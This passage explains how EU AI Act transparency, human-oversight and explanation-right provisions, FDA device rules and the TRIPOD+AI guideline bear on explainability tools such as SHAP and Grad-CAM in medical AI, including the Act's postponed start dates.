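The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the intended purpose, the tested accuracy and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. When appropriate, they must also give performance for particular groups. "Where applicable", they must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but the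 article does not specify a method.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. The copy of the article published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya gives interpretation tools as an example of what to take into account for correct interpretation. A persuasive heat map could help staff interpret an output but also make them rely on it too much, as some reader studies found.

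Neither article applies yet. The amending regulation of July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, sets two start dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products regulated under the laws in Annex I, which include those on medical devices.

The requirements for medical devices could still change. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because product law already gives equal or better protection. Systems on the market before the start date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

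The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A table of SHAP values alone would not do this, because it doesn't show what staff did with the prediction.

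Few diagnostic models fall under this right. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the health uses in Annex III include emergency patient triage and health insurance pricing. The European Commission also gives the example of software that evaluates eligibility for preventive screening. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* concludes that the right does not apply to medical devices. That is a little too broad, because one system can be both a regulated product and an Annex III use, according to the amending regulation.

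Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, but the right it grants may have little practical effect before December 2027. The amendment doesn't postpone the article by name, but it does postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* adds that several countries had yet to appoint authorities to supervise certain AI systems.

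Günther and colleagues argue that explanation cards could help providers meet Article 13. Their argument is reasonable, but no regulator has endorsed the cards. European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards for the Act. Once the EU publishes references to those standards in its Official Journal, a provider that follows them will be legally presumed to comply.

### FDA guidance and TRIPOD+AI

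In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many clinical AI products as medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes some decision-support software. One condition of the exclusion is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation. SHAP values alone are weak support for such a review, because they show which inputs moved the output but not whether the recommendation makes medical sense.

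Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exclusion, so adding Grad-CAM to an X-ray classifier doesn't change its legal status. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* notes that such software remains subject to FDA oversight whatever explanations it provides.

In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published joint, non-binding transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The regulators ask developers to communicate the intended use, performance, limitations, data characteristics and monitoring plans, as well as information about the model's approach "where appropriate".

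TRIPOD+AI is a reporting guideline for studies of prediction models. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* describes it as concerned mainly with complete reporting of methods rather than how to interpret models, so the paper proposes its own checks. The paper links SHAP to item 12e of the checklist, but elsewhere describes that item as covering discrimination, calibration (whether predicted risks match observed rates) and clinical utility. A study can therefore follow TRIPOD+AI without a SHAP plot, and adding one doesn't replace those measurements.
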